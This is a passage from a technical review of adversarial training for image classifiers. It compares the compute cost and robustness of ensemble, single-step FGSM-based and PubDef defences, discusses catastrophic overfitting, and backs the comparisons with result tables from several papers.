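Storage is not the main obstacle to computing the source gradients in advance. Step-LL uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so one bit per pixel value is enough, and the developer can still vary ε from one visit to the next. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 pixel values. For 1.28 million images, that makes

268,203 × 1,280,000 / 8 bytes ≈ 43 GB

for each fixed source, or 86 GB for the two behind ens3. A single disk holds that easily.

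Random cropping is a bigger problem. ImageNet training normally shows the network a different crop of each photograph in every epoch, often mirrored or with altered colours. A stored gradient is correct for only one of these views. The developer can cut the matching piece out of a stored map of gradient signs, but the source model's gradient for the new crop would be different, so the perturbation becomes weaker by an unknown amount.

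Computing new signs for every crop solves this but removes the saving. Over 280 epochs, the ens3 network trains on each photograph about 93 times with a perturbation from a fixed source. Storing a separate map for each of these views would take about 4 terabytes, and computing them would take 93 passes, which is the difference between 420 and 327. Stored gradients save computation only when the developer reuses them, either by training on a few fixed crops, which reduces the variety of the data, or by training several networks on the same stored examples. For a single network with ordinary cropping, 420 is the more realistic figure.

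### Smaller budgets and larger networks

Later work on ImageNet mostly uses a budget of 4/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. The results look far better than those of 2018, which used a budget four times as large but a less demanding attack, PGD with random target classes.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists its own models alongside the leading models of the time. The table shows a selection from that list, with compute for the whole adversarial training run in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

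| Model | Parameters | Images seen in training | PGD steps | Compute | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 104 million | 128 million | 3 | 1.3 | 73.5% | 48.9% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 384 million | 3 | 2.4 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 384 million | 3 | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 304 million | 5.2 billion | 2, then 3 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
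| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 5.2 billion | 2, then 3 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The first row is the most useful for comparing compute. RobArch-L saw 128 million images, or 100 epochs of ImageNet, with three attack steps and one update each. Counted as before, that is 400 passes, slightly fewer than the 420 of the ens3 run. It kept 48.9% accuracy under a strong white-box attack. Kurakin and colleagues' Step-LL-trained network, which was about as vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks as the ensemble-trained ones, kept 7.5% at 4/255 under a much weaker attack. Newer architectures and better training recipes account for part of the difference, and a pass through RobArch-L doesn't take the same amount of compute as a pass through Inception v3. Still, at around 400 passes, single-step transfer no longer has an obvious advantage in compute.

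Swin-L, which Reznik and colleagues were still using as a strong robust model in November 2026, trained for 300 epochs, or about 1,200 passes.

The last two rows are for training runs that also used more data. Wang and colleagues trained on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion images and captions from the web. These images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each altered image to its caption, using a fixed text model to represent the captions. The network processed 5.12 billion images in this first stage, as many as in 4,000 epochs of ImageNet.

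Wang and colleagues reduced the compute needed by starting with small images and a weaker attack. The long first stage used images 84 pixels wide and a two-step attack. A short second stage used images 224 pixels wide and three steps, and an even shorter one used images 336 pixels wide. The largest run took about 12 times the compute of Swin-L. They estimate that using full resolution and full attack strength throughout would have taken about 250 times the compute of Swin-L.

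In tests on a smaller network trained on ImageNet, reducing the first stage's images from 224 pixels to 112 cut the compute by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. At the smaller size, one-step and three-step attacks in that stage led to the same final accuracy of 52.5%, and the one-step attack used half the compute. Without the short second stage, accuracy was 39.3%. Single-step attacks were thus good enough for most of the training, provided that the developer computed them on the current network and finished with a stronger attack.

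More data also improved robustness to types of perturbation not used in training. The ViT-g/14 trained only on perturbations limited per pixel, but it reached 70.4% accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2. The best earlier model in the comparison reached 56.2%.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet by using a larger network and more synthetic training images. If they used the customary perturbation bound of 4/255, that is half a point above the ViT-g/14. During training, the loss oscillated and the network overfit to its adversarial examples, so they adjusted the procedure to limit both problems.

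*Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues) examines whether robustness scores on the leaderboard are too high because the synthetic training images closely resemble the test images. Such an effect could matter when a lead is only half a point.

Researchers have also applied large-scale adversarial training to models that aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on web-scale data, using adversarial examples from the start, whereas earlier work had only fine-tuned already trained models on such examples. They report robustness on ImageNet about 20% above the previous best models of this type.

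*Generalist++* (2025) reports that most adversarial training is still limited to small datasets because of the computation it requires. Its own ImageNet experiments use three PGD steps in the attack instead of ten to save computation.

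## Comparisons of cheap methods: single-step training on the model's own gradients

Tramèr and colleagues used adversarial examples from other networks because single-step training on a network's own gradients had failed. Three years later, in *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got this simpler method to work on CIFAR-10 by changing FGSM's starting point and step size. Their version needs no source models, so a developer who wants white-box robustness with little compute may no longer need transferred examples.

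### A random start and a larger step

The method begins at a random point in the box around the image. It computes one gradient there, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the box. The network trains only on the resulting images. An epoch takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

Wong and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. Every run in the table also used two general speed-ups: a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic.

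| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
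| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| Free training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The best single-step run did not need early stopping. Early stopping preserved some robustness in two runs that otherwise ended with none, but those networks were about 15 points less accurate on clean images.

Wong and colleagues call their method as effective as PGD training. They base this on a comparison with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack. The best single-step run was 4.6 points behind PGD training with the same speed-ups and took less than a fifth of the time. Much of the time saved over earlier work comes from the speed-ups, since the published PGD run had taken about 83 hours. On ImageNet, the single-step method reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, but at a perturbation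 budget of only 2/255.

### Why the 2017 trial failed

Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM, which also starts with a random step, and it had only 18.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Vivek and Babu (2020) repeated the experiment with another network in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*. Their R+FGSM-trained network had 28.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 91.2% for a PGD-trained one.

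Wong and colleagues point to the random start and the step size, both more restricted in R+FGSM. When R+FGSM splits the budget evenly between its random step and its gradient step, each pixel value either moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss or returns to its original value. If the loss is linear, the example achieves on average half of the maximum increase in loss. Wong and colleagues draw the start from the whole range the budget allows, take a full-sized step, and clip only at the end. With α = 10/255, about 62% of pixel values end at the loss-increasing edge of that range, and the average increase for a linear loss is 86% of the maximum.

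The training examples apparently have to be varied as well as strong. A step of 16/255 moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, which gives the maximum gain on a linear loss, yet the model trained with that step lost all its robustness. The trials also used different datasets and budgets, so the gap between 18.0% and 46.06% does not measure the effect of the start and step size alone.

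### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the zero-accuracy rows "catastrophic overfitting". During single-step training, the network suddenly loses robustness to iterative attacks but still resists the attack used in training.

Pan followed the collapse closely by training a ResNet-18 on plain FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In three runs, it came between epochs 19 and 21. In one of them, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Images that the network had classified by a small margin tended to lose their robustness first.

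Catastrophic overfitting is the abrupt move into the degenerate minimum, the state in which such a run ends. After the collapse, FGSM no longer produces harmful perturbations, so the network is in effect training on clean images, which would explain why clean accuracy rises. Short iterative attacks can also fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed.

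In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and moved images different distances along its FGSM direction. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The harmful region lay between the clean image and the training example, where a fixed-size step jumps over it. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had varied ε in their 2016 recipe to avoid a related problem.

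### Noise, gradient alignment and reuse

*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which makes the training examples more varied. It adds uniform noise to the image, from a range that may be wider than the budget ε, and then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image using the gradient there. It doesn't clip the result to the budget, because it treats the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack. For example, if ε is 8 grey levels and the noise runs from −16 to 16, a pixel value of 120 might receive noise of +11 and then a step of +8, reaching 139. Random-start FGSM could go no higher than 128. N-FGSM takes the same amount of computation as FGSM.

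GradAlign instead changes the loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, the 2020 paper that found misaligned gradients in a network with only four filters, introduced it. At each update, the developer computes the input gradient at the image and at a random point in the box, then adds a penalty proportional to one minus their cosine. In the single-pixel example of a degenerate minimum, the gradient at the image has the opposite sign to the gradient in 90% of the box. One minus the cosine is 2 at those points and 0 elsewhere, an average of 1.8. The penalty is zero for a network whose loss has the same slope throughout the box. It acts directly on the misleading gradient, but minimizing it requires differentiating through the gradients, which is slow.

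GradAlign can also fail to prevent collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255 in which all three GradAlign runs and all three random-start FGSM runs collapsed and finished with 0% accuracy under 10-step PGD.

A third group of methods reuses earlier computation. Free training, which Awad and colleagues used for their robust networks, replays each batch several times and updates the network and the perturbation together each time. The perturbation carries over from one replay to the next and from one batch to the next. The developer divides the number of epochs by the number of replays, so the total computation matches ordinary training. Wong and colleagues arrived at their random start by asking why Free training worked. A perturbation left over from different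 images is unlikely to be a good attack on new ones, so they guessed that any non-zero start would work.

Prior-guided starts, as in the 2022 method FGSM-PGI, use a separate perturbation for each image. The developer stores an image's perturbation from earlier epochs and starts the next single-step attack from there, so the attack accumulates steps over training. A penalty also keeps the network's outputs at the start and end of the step close. The drawback is that storing perturbations for all of ImageNet would take about 343 GB at one byte per pixel value, eight times as much as storing one source model's gradient signs in Ensemble Adversarial Training.

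### More than twenty methods under the same settings

Published results for these methods come from different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty of the methods for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and no extra data. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the figures are averages over three runs. All the networks in the table used weight averaging, in which the final parameters are a running average of the parameters during training.

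| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 | 14.9% | 135 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |
| Free | 75.2% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
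| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 55.8% | 49.9% | 44 | 19.6% | 187 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |

LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, comes within half a point of PGD training's robustness on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on Tiny ImageNet. It takes about 40% of the time PGD training does. N-FGSM is a few points less robust but needs no more computation than plain FGSM. GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny ImageNet and was less robust.

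Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The comparison favours single-step methods more if one uses the other PGD result, which was trained without weight averaging and reaches only 44.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but the single-step methods all used weight averaging. The comparison also depends on the attack, since LIET beats PGD training by almost two points under 50-step PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack.

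Plain FGSM's 37.3% comes from a network saved before the collapse, because the benchmark keeps whichever checkpoint in each run does best against 10-step PGD on validation images. The final network would do much worse. Random-start FGSM also remained unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points under AutoAttack across its three CIFAR-10 runs.

### An adaptive step and a different loss

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size as the loss surface changes. It starts from a random point and computes a gradient g there. For each pixel value, it draws a step size between 0 and α* and moves in the direction of g's sign. The weight update then requires a backward pass at the new point, which also supplies the input gradient g′ at almost no extra cost. From these, SORA computes

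v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

and sets the next maximum step to α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)), using a moving average of v.

If the gradient has not changed, v is 1 and the step can be as large as 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the maximum step is 16/255 when v is 1, about 10/255 when v is 0.5, and about 5/255 when v is 0. Teymourian and colleagues call this a second-order method because the change between g and g′ reflects curvature. In one CIFAR-10 run, a related measure, the cosine between g and g′, began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy diverged, so it can also serve as a warning.

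They tested it with a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Training | PathMNIST clean | AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST shows that stability on CIFAR-10 is a poor predictor of stability on other datasets. SORA used the same settings on every dataset, while the other methods used the best single configuration from earlier work. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size cut SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing it made little difference on CIFAR-10, because SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout.

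You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack as it is and replace the training loss. Let z and z′ be the logits on the clean and perturbed images, p the clean probabilities, and e the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They prove that the loss on the perturbed image is at most

L(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − e) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

and train on this bound. For the logits (5, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) from the logit-pairing example, with the first class correct, the three terms are 0.02, 0.07 and 1.25. They add up to 1.34, although the loss on the perturbed image is only 0.35. Almost all of the bound is therefore the same squared distance that logit pairing penalises.

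The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so if the attack is weak, a low bound implies nothing about the worst case. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, before and after the change of loss. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% → 71.13% | 44.66% → 41.54% | 43.34% → 38.48% | 0.86 → 1.16 |
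| N-FGSM | 81.21% → 80.76% | 47.36% → 49.60% | 45.17% → 47.00% | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 82.93% → 79.75% | 47.74% → 50.82% | 45.75% → 47.33% | 3.02 → 3.27 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% → 80.45% | 51.75% → 52.43% | 48.41% → 48.35% | 0.89 → 1.19 |
| 10-step PGD | 81.53% → 80.24% | 51.82% → 53.39% | 48.33% → 49.91% | 2.34 → 2.64 |

The new loss made random-start FGSM worse, which You and Lee attribute to the poor quality of that method's adversarial examples. The loss helped PGD training about as much as it helped N-FGSM, so it did little to close the gap between them.

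### A hidden trigger or drifting weights

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small trigger pattern to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern shared by all images of a class, and the network predicts the label from that pattern, much as in label leaking.

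For their main evidence, Zhao and colleagues penalised the part of the perturbation that images of the same class had in common. Random-start FGSM then no longer collapsed at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 14.8%. A penalty on unusually large deviations in the weights also prevented the collapse and gave 15.7% accuracy. But in a collapsed network, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any trigger must be a small component of the perturbation, as they acknowledge.

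Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. A running average of the weights drifts more slowly. While the FGSM-trained network collapsed, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under that attack falls more than 8 points below its best value.

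With this safeguard, a single-step method that also penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%, 26.90% and 19.77%, but a run took about two hours, compared with 1.05 for the single-step method. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the safeguard and none of four did with it, though Pan notes that four runs cannot rule out a true failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard was never needed on the other two datasets, so the gains there come from the underlying method. It also did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

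The two explanations may both be right, since one describes what the network learns and the other describes how its weights reach that state. Changing the perturbations prevented collapse in one set of experiments, and resetting the weights prevented it in the other. The two sets used different budgets, and neither result rules out the other explanation.

### The missing baseline

Ensemble Adversarial Training does not appear in the FastAT benchmark or in the main comparisons by Wong, You, Teymourian, Zhao, Pan and their colleagues. Vivek and Babu included it in 2020, with three choices of source models, and compared it with their own single-step methods. One of these uses R+FGSM in a new way, by training on FGSM examples and penalising the squared distance between the network's logits on the FGSM and R+FGSM versions of each image. That distance grows when the gradient becomes misleading.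 On MNIST, training on both kinds of example without the penalty gave 33.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD, and the penalty raised it to 90.0%.

The table shows their results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The transferred attacks used momentum and came from undefended networks.

| Training | Clean | White-box PGD, 20 steps | Transferred from VGG-11 | Transferred from DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
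| FGSM | 94.0% | 0.01% | 76.4% | 86.4% |
| Ensemble | 92.8–93.1% | 0.9–7.1% | 80.4–84.4% | 87.7–89.4% |
| FGSM with R+FGSM penalty | 83.5% | 49.1% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| PGD | 86.3% | 47.9% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Against white-box attacks, the penalty made a single-step method about as robust as PGD training, while training on examples transferred from other models gave very little robustness. On 100 ImageNet classes, white-box accuracy was about 3% for ensemble training, 30% for the penalty and 34% for PGD training. Vivek and Babu did not run AutoAttack, but they report that accuracy levelled off as they added PGD steps to the attack.

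Ensemble training did better under transferred attacks, partly because it kept more clean accuracy. But on the ImageNet subset, plain FGSM training kept 72.9% and 74.7% accuracy under the two transferred momentum attacks, slightly more than any of the three ensemble-trained networks.

Developers who want white-box robustness on small images with little compute therefore have better options than training on transferred examples. Transferred examples might still improve those options. Examples from a fixed source model can penalise a misleading gradient, so mixing a few into N-FGSM training might delay a collapse, but none of these studies tests this. The recent benchmarks mostly measure white-box accuracy, so they do not show whether N-FGSM or LIET would resist transferred attacks better than Ensemble Adversarial Training. They also do not measure Ensemble Adversarial Training's training time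 on the same hardware, or compare any of these methods on the full ImageNet at 16/255, the scale at which Tramèr and colleagues tested theirs.

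## Defending only against attacks from public models

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues gave up on white-box robustness for ImageNet and concentrated on black-box attackers. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the aim further, to attackers who use only public models. Its method, PubDef, also trains a network on examples from fixed source models, but computes them with PGD instead of a single step. Against these attackers, PubDef networks are more accurate than iteratively trained ones, and they lose little clean accuracy.

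### An attacker who cannot train a model

The attacker has the parameters of every public model for the task and a list of known attack algorithms. They pick one model and one algorithm, compute an adversarial example and submit it. They can submit several examples, but they can't train or fine-tune a network, or run an attack that learns from many queries. This makes them weaker than Tramèr and colleagues' non-interactive attacker, who can repeat the defender's training procedure and attack the resulting copy.

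A white-box attacker can choose any point in the box around an image. An attacker restricted to 24 public models and 11 algorithms has 24 × 11 = 264 options, so the defender needs to handle only about 264 points per image.

Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and picks the model-algorithm pair that causes the most errors over the whole test set. Goodfellow's per-image measure would be stricter.

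### The game and the training loss

Sitawarin and colleagues model attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images. In the simple version, the defender trains a separate network against each attack and picks one at random to classify the image. Suppose there are two attacks, and each network is 95% accurate against its own attack and 50% against the other. Picking each network half the time gives 72.5% accuracy against either attack. With PGD attacks from four real source models, the best mixed strategies gave the defender 73.0% accuracy.

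In the second version, the defender trains one network against all the attacks together:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f_θ(x_adv,i), y) ]

Each i stands for one pair of source model and attack algorithm, x_adv,i is the example that the pair produces, and the weights πᵢ add up to 1. PubDef's transferred examples do not depend on θ, as in Ensemble Adversarial Training, but PubDef uses no self-generated examples. No known method efficiently finds the best strategies for this version of the game, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways of setting the weights. With equal weights, a single network was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accurate against the same four attacks.

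Random needs the least computation because it draws only one pair for each training step. All uses every pair with equal weight. Top-1 uses only the pair with the highest current loss. This resembles the inner maximization, but it searches a short list of examples instead of the whole box. DynamicLoss weights each pair in proportion to a moving average of its loss. If the averages for three pairs are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%.

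On CIFAR-10, the choice made little difference. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst attack ranged from 57.3% with Top-1 to 63.0% with DynamicLoss. Random reached 58.6% and All reached 62.3%.

### One source for each kind of training

Training on all 24 public models would take too much computation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a source model was trained mattered more than its architecture, and they sorted the models into four groups:

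- ordinary training;
- adversarial training with a limit on each pixel (L∞);
- adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length (L2);
- training for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur.

They take the most robust public model from each of the last three groups and any model from the first. They then test the trained network against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group is a much more damaging source than the one they picked, they swap it in and train again. They made one swap each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have three sources each because they found few public L2 models for those datasets.

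This procedure gives the defender some information about the test. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the attacks used to evaluate the final network were also used to help choose its sources.

### Results against 264 attacks

PubDef trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with no extra data. The iteratively trained networks are the best on RobustBench with those architectures. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the most effective of the 264 attacks.

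| Dataset | Training | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | iterative | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | iterative | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | iterative | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

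Sitawarin and colleagues do not give numerical values for the perturbation budgets. RobustBench, the source of their iteratively trained networks, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so these are the likely values. If so, the ImageNet test used a quarter of the budget in the 2017 experiments, so the 63.0% cannot be compared with the 73.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported.

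The comparison with iterative training is questionable on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because the iteratively trained networks for those datasets are also on the list of 24 source models. The paper's definition of a transfer attack requires the target to be outside that list, but the paper does not mention removing either network when it was the target. If they stayed on it, the worst attack on each was a white-box attack. The accuracies are consistent with this. The attacks lowered the iteratively trained networks' accuracy by 36.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 26.8 on ImageNet, but by only 16.5 on CIFAR-10, where the network is not on the list. CIFAR-10 therefore gives the fairest comparison, and PubDef still leads there by almost 20 points.

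Comparing only networks with the same architecture also leaves out the most robust ones. If PubDef's perturbation budget on ImageNet was 4/255, the much larger ViT-g/14 is more accurate under white-box AutoAttack (71.0%) than PubDef's ResNet-50 is under a transferred attack. PubDef's advantage is therefore clearest for developers who need a small network or lack the resources for a very large training run.

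Sitawarin and colleagues describe Ensemble Adversarial Training but do not test it. Instead, they test two newer defences against transferred attacks, TRS and DVERGE, which had outperformed it in earlier work. DVERGE trains several networks on adversarial examples made from one another and combines their predictions. On CIFAR-10, it reached 33.4% accuracy under the worst attack, or 59.6% when combined with adversarial training.

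### New sources and new algorithms

PubDef trained only on PGD examples from three or four of the 24 sources. The next table shows the effects of unfamiliar sources and unfamiliar algorithms separately.

| Attacker's source | Attacker's algorithm | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in training | PGD | 90.3% | 52.6% | 70.6% |
| new | PGD | 90.3% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| used in training | new | 90.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
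| new | new | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef lost two points when the source model changed and 7.6 when the attack algorithm changed. The strongest attack combined momentum with several image transformations and used an ordinary ResNet-50 as its source. All 11 algorithms date from 2022 or earlier. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 used a single undefended source model to break the ensemble-trained networks of 2017, so the 63.0% could also drop under newer attacks.

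An attacker can also compute adversarial examples on several public models together. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four source models and ran all 11 algorithms on each group. The best of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was weaker than the best attack from a single source.

### Which sources matter

Removing one source group at a time from PubDef's training on CIFAR-10 had very uneven effects.

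| Source groups in training | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| without ordinary | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| without L∞ | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| without L2 | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| without corruption | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In each case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Adding more models from the same groups, to train on 8, 12 or all 24 sources, raised accuracy under the worst attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

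Tramèr and colleagues concluded that diversity among the source models added little. Their source models differed in architecture, but all had ordinary training, as did the held-out models used to generate the attacks. PubDef's results suggest that diversity in training method matters much more, at least when the attacker can use robust models too. This agrees with the domain-adaptation bound.

A poor choice of sources can remove the advantage over iterative training. When Sitawarin and colleagues drew four CIFAR-10 sources at random, regardless of group, average accuracy under the worst attack was 62.9%, about six points below iterative training. When they drew one at random from each group, it was 77.3%.

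Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the box, so a few examples can cover it. Perturbations from two L2 sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, and those from two L∞ sources had 0.23. For these groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the perturbations of an image. But each group had only four sources and 11 algorithms, so there were at most 44 directions per image, and the analysis covered three images. Among ordinary networks the average cosine similarity was only 0.04, and the researchers acknowledge that their explanation does not account for PubDef's good results against that group.

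*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also finds that the best source depends on the target's training. On average, defended sources were better against defended targets and undefended sources were better against undefended ones. Awad and colleagues found defended sources better against both. Their result for undefended targets may differ because their robust sources had trained at a small budget. Either way, a defender who trains only on examples from ordinary networks leaves out the sources most likely to defeat a robust model.

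### The cost of stored PGD examples

PubDef computes its adversarial examples before training and reuses them. By default, it stores four versions of each image for each source, computed from different random starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate the total time as

16T + 0.2NT

where T is the time for one epoch of iterative adversarial training and N is the number of epochs. The first term covers four sources, four versions and ten PGD steps. The second covers training on one clean and one adversarial image at a time. For 50 epochs, the total is 26T, compared with 50T for iterative training. An October 2023 version of the paper put adversarial training at five to ten times longer than ordinary training, while the later version gives about twice.

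For the Random loss, the formula gives 160 gradient passes for the attacks and 100 for training, or 260 in total, compared with about 500 for 10-step PGD training. The ImageNet network with 63.0% accuracy instead used DynamicLoss, which trains on examples from all three sources at every step. By the same arithmetic, it needed about 120 passes for the attacks and 200 for training, or 320 in total.

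The saving also depends on comparing PubDef with adversarial training that uses a 10-step attack. Recent adversarial training on ImageNet often uses three steps, and 50 epochs would then take about 200 passes, fewer than PubDef needs. The formula counts a pass through a source model the same as one through the trained network, although the most robust public models are often much larger.

A developer can reduce the computation by storing fewer versions. With one version instead of four, accuracy under the worst attack fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. Cropping makes stored gradients awkward for Ensemble Adversarial Training, but the results suggest that a network can still learn from PubDef's stored examples. PubDef crops each ImageNet photograph before computing the attack, then crops the stored result again during training, so the perturbation no longer fits the final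 crop exactly. Once the examples exist, training another network on them takes only 0.2T per epoch.

### White-box and query attacks

PubDef has no white-box robustness. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the defender has to keep the parameters secret. If the model runs on users' devices, an attacker can extract the parameters.

It is also weak against attackers who can send many queries. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack, which queries the target for its output probabilities. The noise in the table is a separate defence that adds random values with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each input.

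| Training | Noise | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Iterative | no | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | no | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary | yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Iterative | yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef slightly outperforms iterative training under attack and is about four points more accurate on clean images. However, the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by seven points, which removes most of its advantage over iterative training on that measure. Noise also raises the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%, so most of the protection against queries comes from the noise rather than PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues caution that existing query defences may fail against an attacker who knows about them.

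### Attackers who train their own source

Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could collect data, train a private source model and perhaps get past PubDef, but they do not test this. A study of Gmail's malware detection gives some idea of how much the attacker could gain.

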